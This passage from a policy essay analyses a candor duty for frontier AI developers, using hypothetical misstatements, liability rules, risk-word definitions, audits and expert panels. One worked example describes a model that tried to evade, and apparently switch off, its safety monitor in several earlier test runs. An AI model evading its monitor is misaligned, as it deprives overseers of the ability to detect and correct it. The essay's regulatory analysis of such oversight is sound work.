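- **Training time.** An engineer tells the inspector over lunch, "Training took about sixty days." It took 74, because he had forgotten a restart.
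- **Access to the weights.** The company writes, "Forty-one people can download the model's weights," meaning the parameters that someone would need to run a copy. A group of contractors also had access, so the true number was 101. The company's security manual required a check of group permissions, which nobody did.

Test results:

- **Nerve agents.** The company writes, "The released model refused all 500 requests for help with nerve agents." An outside testing firm had loaded an earlier version by mistake. The company had checked the file's cryptographic hash when it handed over the model, and the firm had confirmed in writing that it tested that file. The released version refuses only 463 of the requests.
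- **Evading the monitor.** The company writes, "In our final test, the model tried to evade its monitor in none of 400 runs." That is true. In three earlier tests, the same version tried to in 9, 14 and 11 of 400 runs. The policy officer who wrote the statement never asked about earlier tests.

Opinions:

- **Catching sabotage.** The company writes, "We think our monitoring has an 80% chance of catching a serious attempt at sabotage." It adds that one of its two outside reviewers put the chance at 40%. Several other experts think 80% is far too high.
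- **Theft of the weights.** The head of security signs a statement that the risk of someone stealing the weights this year is "low", which the Authority's schedule defines as under 1%. She had told an insurer that week that she thought the chance was 15%.

| Statement | Fair reading | False or misleading? | State of mind | Material? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | Training took roughly two months | False | Careless slip | No | The company corrects the inspector's note |
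| Access to the weights | 41 people, including contractors, have access | False | Negligence | Yes, because it affects the risk of theft | Civil penalty |
| Nerve agents | The version on sale refused every request | False | Blameless | Always (version tested) | Correction within two working days of discovery, no penalty |
| Evading the monitor | The model almost never tries to evade its monitor | True but misleading | Negligence | Always (runs left out) | Civil penalty |
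| Catching sabotage | This is the company's honest estimate | Neither | Sincere belief | Yes | No violation |
| Theft of the weights | The signer believes the chance is under 1% | False, because she didn't believe it | Knowledge | Yes | Crime, and a civil penalty for the company |

The company penalised for its statement about the monitor might say that it reported its latest and best test, in which the model never tried to evade the monitor. But the model had tried in 34 of the 1,200 earlier runs, or 2.8%, and at that rate the chance of no attempts in 400 runs is about one in 100,000. Something about the test must have changed, and an official who saw all four results would have asked what.

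Only the error about access to the weights leads to a fine, although the nerve-agent statement is more dangerous. That is the right result if fines are meant to make companies check their claims, because the company had already checked the nerve-agent statement as well as anyone could expect. The Authority still gets the correct figure and can act on it.

The estimate about sabotage shows a limit of the clause. An official who thinks 80% is absurd can't penalise the company for it, but she can ask in writing how many staged sabotage attempts the monitoring has caught. The company's answer can be wrong because it will report a test result.

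The theft case depends on the schedule of risk words. Without it, the head of security could say that she considers 15% low. Even with it, she might have a defence if the question on the insurer's form was about a broader event, such as any leak of confidential data. A jury would then have to decide whether the two figures described the same risk.

### Strict liability or knowledge?

Some people would hold developers liable for any materially false statement, even a blameless one. The main argument for this is that developers hold the evidence. California's expert working group, quoted in the committee's analysis, wrote that AI companies "possess the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks". An authority that had to prove carelessness would have to rely mostly on the developer's own records. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a forum post explaining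 the law, guesses that it would be hard to show in court that a statement fell outside the good-faith defence.

The case for penalising only knowing falsehoods is that the science is unsettled and fear of penalties discourages disclosure. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a July 2026 commentary on a federal AI bill called the FRONTIER Act, describes how people in American aviation who promptly volunteer reports of near misses almost always escape discipline, so they have little reason to hide them.

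A calculation shows how each rule affects a company's incentives. Suppose a careful check would cut the chance that a claim is false from 30% to 10%, the authority detects one false claim in ten, and the fine is $1 million. Suppose also that a company that skips the check is liable for any false claim the authority detects.

| Rule | Expected fine without the check | Expected fine with the check | Most the company would pay for the check |
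|---|---|---|---|
| Liability without fault | $30,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Negligence | $30,000 | $0 | $30,000 |
| Knowledge | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A negligence standard gives developers the strongest reason to check and imposes no liability on careful ones, but only if courts can tell which developers were careful. The clause makes this easier by requiring the developer, which holds the evidence, to prove that it took care. In a criminal case, prosecutors would have to prove everything, including that the developer was careless.

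All the amounts in the table are small. A serious attempt to bring out a model's dangerous abilities could easily cost more than $30,000, so a fine of this size would not justify the expense on its own, though companies also worry about their reputations. Catching every false claim instead of one in ten would have the same effect as raising the fine to $10 million.

### Vagueness and silence

A candor duty fails mainly when companies respond by saying less. A commenter on the forum post argued that SB 53's ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid discussing catastrophic risk at all. The post's author replied that the law also requires companies to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't avoid the subject completely. The commenter answered that these requirements don't cover interviews and blog posts, where silence is still the safest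 choice.

The commenter is right about interviews, so the illustrative clause covers only required documents and statements to the Authority. It therefore leaves out part of what California's ban covers. An executive could mislead the public on a podcast without breaking the clause, though investors might still sue. That gap is probably worth accepting so that people inside these companies can discuss risk frankly in public.

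Required documents can be empty too. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that SB 53 sets no standards for what a framework must contain. According to ARI, a company could even announce that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks". It could also drop a commitment by publishing a new policy. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) says xAI complies with SB 53 through a "barebones" framework that describes the company's practices in cursory and general terms, although xAI's founder, Elon Musk, often warns that superintelligence could threaten human existence.

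xAI isn't the only company with this problem. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about important steps like pausing development. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they relied on words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. The study covers what companies wrote, not what they did, and its authors accept that some discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain. But a company that copied the best practice already in use on each criterion would score 51%, so much of the vagueness is avoidable.

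### Do the remedies work?

Mandatory fields work well for claims, but not for sentences like "We take misuse seriously and may consider further safeguards as appropriate." A company that writes this has no method or uncertainty to report, because it hasn't asserted anything that could be wrong. A company could also fill every field with vague phrases like "standard methods" and "some uncertainty".

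The Authority therefore needs the power to reject an inadequate document and treat it as missing. Bullock favours a similar power in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from which the FRONTIER Act later developed. That power would let the Commerce Department regulate the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model cards. He notes that Illinois's law gives no agency explicit power to make such rules, while New York's gives its financial regulator some power to do so.

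Defining risk words stops a company from choosing what "low" means after something goes wrong. But a cautious company could call every risk "high", or give a range so wide that it can't be wrong. Calling everything "high" becomes unattractive if that rating triggers extra safeguards. For ranges on events common enough to score, forecasters have a rule that penalises excessive width. If a range is meant to capture the result 90% of the time, its score is:

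width + 20 × (distance by which the result falls outside the range)

Lower scores are better. Suppose a company predicts that its monitors will catch between 5% and 99% of staged sabotage attempts. If they catch 80%, its score is 94, the width of the range. A second company that predicted 70% to 85% would score 15 for the same result. If the second company's monitors caught 60%, it would score 215, which is 15 for the width plus 20 for each of the 10 points by which it missed. In the long run, a company gets its best score by giving the range it really believes. The Authority shouldn't fine anyone over a bad score, but it could demand more testing from companies that keep getting them.

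A duty to answer specific questions is the strongest of these remedies. An inspector who gets the sentence about taking misuse seriously can write back, "How many hours did biologists spend trying to get dangerous help from this version, and what did they get?" The company must give a number, admit that it doesn't know, or break the clause by not answering. "None" would be an acceptable answer, because a candor duty can't make a company test its model. "We do essentially nothing" would also be candid, and the Authority could use that answer to decide where to look next. Legislators who want particular safeguards have to require them separately.

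The duty to answer depends on what officials ask, and they can't ask about a danger they haven't heard of. They also need the legal power to ask. The commentary on the FRONTIER Act criticizes the bill for requiring incident reports without giving the government subpoenas or other means of demanding documents. The bill requires only that a report give the date, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could provide all three without explaining what its model did.

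### Who decides a technical dispute?

Suppose the company that reported no attempts to evade its monitor says it was right to leave out the three earlier tests. It claims that a fault in those tests led the model to switch off the monitor by accident. Somebody has to decide whether the claim about the fault is true.

Agency staff can act fastest, but they may know less than the people they are checking. Ziosi and her co-authors describe SB 53 as relying on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to manage risks while government bodies verify their claims. Bullock doubts that Illinois has the capacity to run a complex audit programme for companies based in other states.

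A panel of outside experts would know more. The EU AI Act already has a scientific panel that can alert regulators to a dangerous model even when it falls below the numerical thresholds. But the pool of independent experts is small. Of the 18 people listed as writers or advisers on the report by Ziosi and her co-authors, one now works at Anthropic, one at OpenAI, and one at the California agency that receives developers' reports. Panel members would have to disclose such ties and sit out cases involving recent employers.

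Auditors can look at the logs themselves. California's legislature dropped an audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, which left enforcement "more 'trust' than 'verify'", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. The legislature also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so the Act doesn't protect outside red-teamers and auditors, as the committee's analysis notes. In Illinois, the state agency and the Attorney General will receive the full audit reports, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026).

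*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such audits. At the lowest level, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the next level, which it recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, auditors have more access to private information and rely less on the company's word. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. An auditor today could therefore check whether the logs support the company's story about the faulty tests, but might not be able to tell if someone had altered the logs.

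Auditors also have a motive to be lenient if the company chooses and pays them. Bullock expects auditors under the Illinois law to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties, limit moves between auditors and developers, and set up an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. They also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of checking the ones a company prefers. An authority could go further by assigning the auditor and charging the developer a fee.

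A court should have the last word on the law, fault and penalties, but judges and juries are poorly placed to work out why a model switched off its monitor. In a civil case, the work could be divided like this:

1. An auditor examines the original logs, reruns the tests if possible, and writes down what happened.
2. The company gets ten working days to point out factual errors. Brundage and colleagues recommend such an opportunity, provided the company can't influence the conclusions.
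3. If the company and agency staff still disagree, three members of the expert panel answer a narrow written question, such as "Did a fault in the test cause these 34 attempts?" They may answer yes, no or unknown.
4. The court accepts that answer unless no reasonable expert could have given it, then decides whether the statement was misleading and whether the company took reasonable care.

If the panel answers "unknown", the company should still pay a penalty, because it should have reported the 34 attempts with its explanation. If the panel finds that the fault caused all of them, the omission probably misled nobody about the model, and the company only has to correct its filing. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop holding, so if the company later changes the monitor, it can't keep citing the panel's answer as evidence about the new one.

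In a criminal trial, the panel's answer could only be evidence. The jury would have to decide for itself whether the statement was material, whether it was false or misleading, and whether the person who made it knew that it was.
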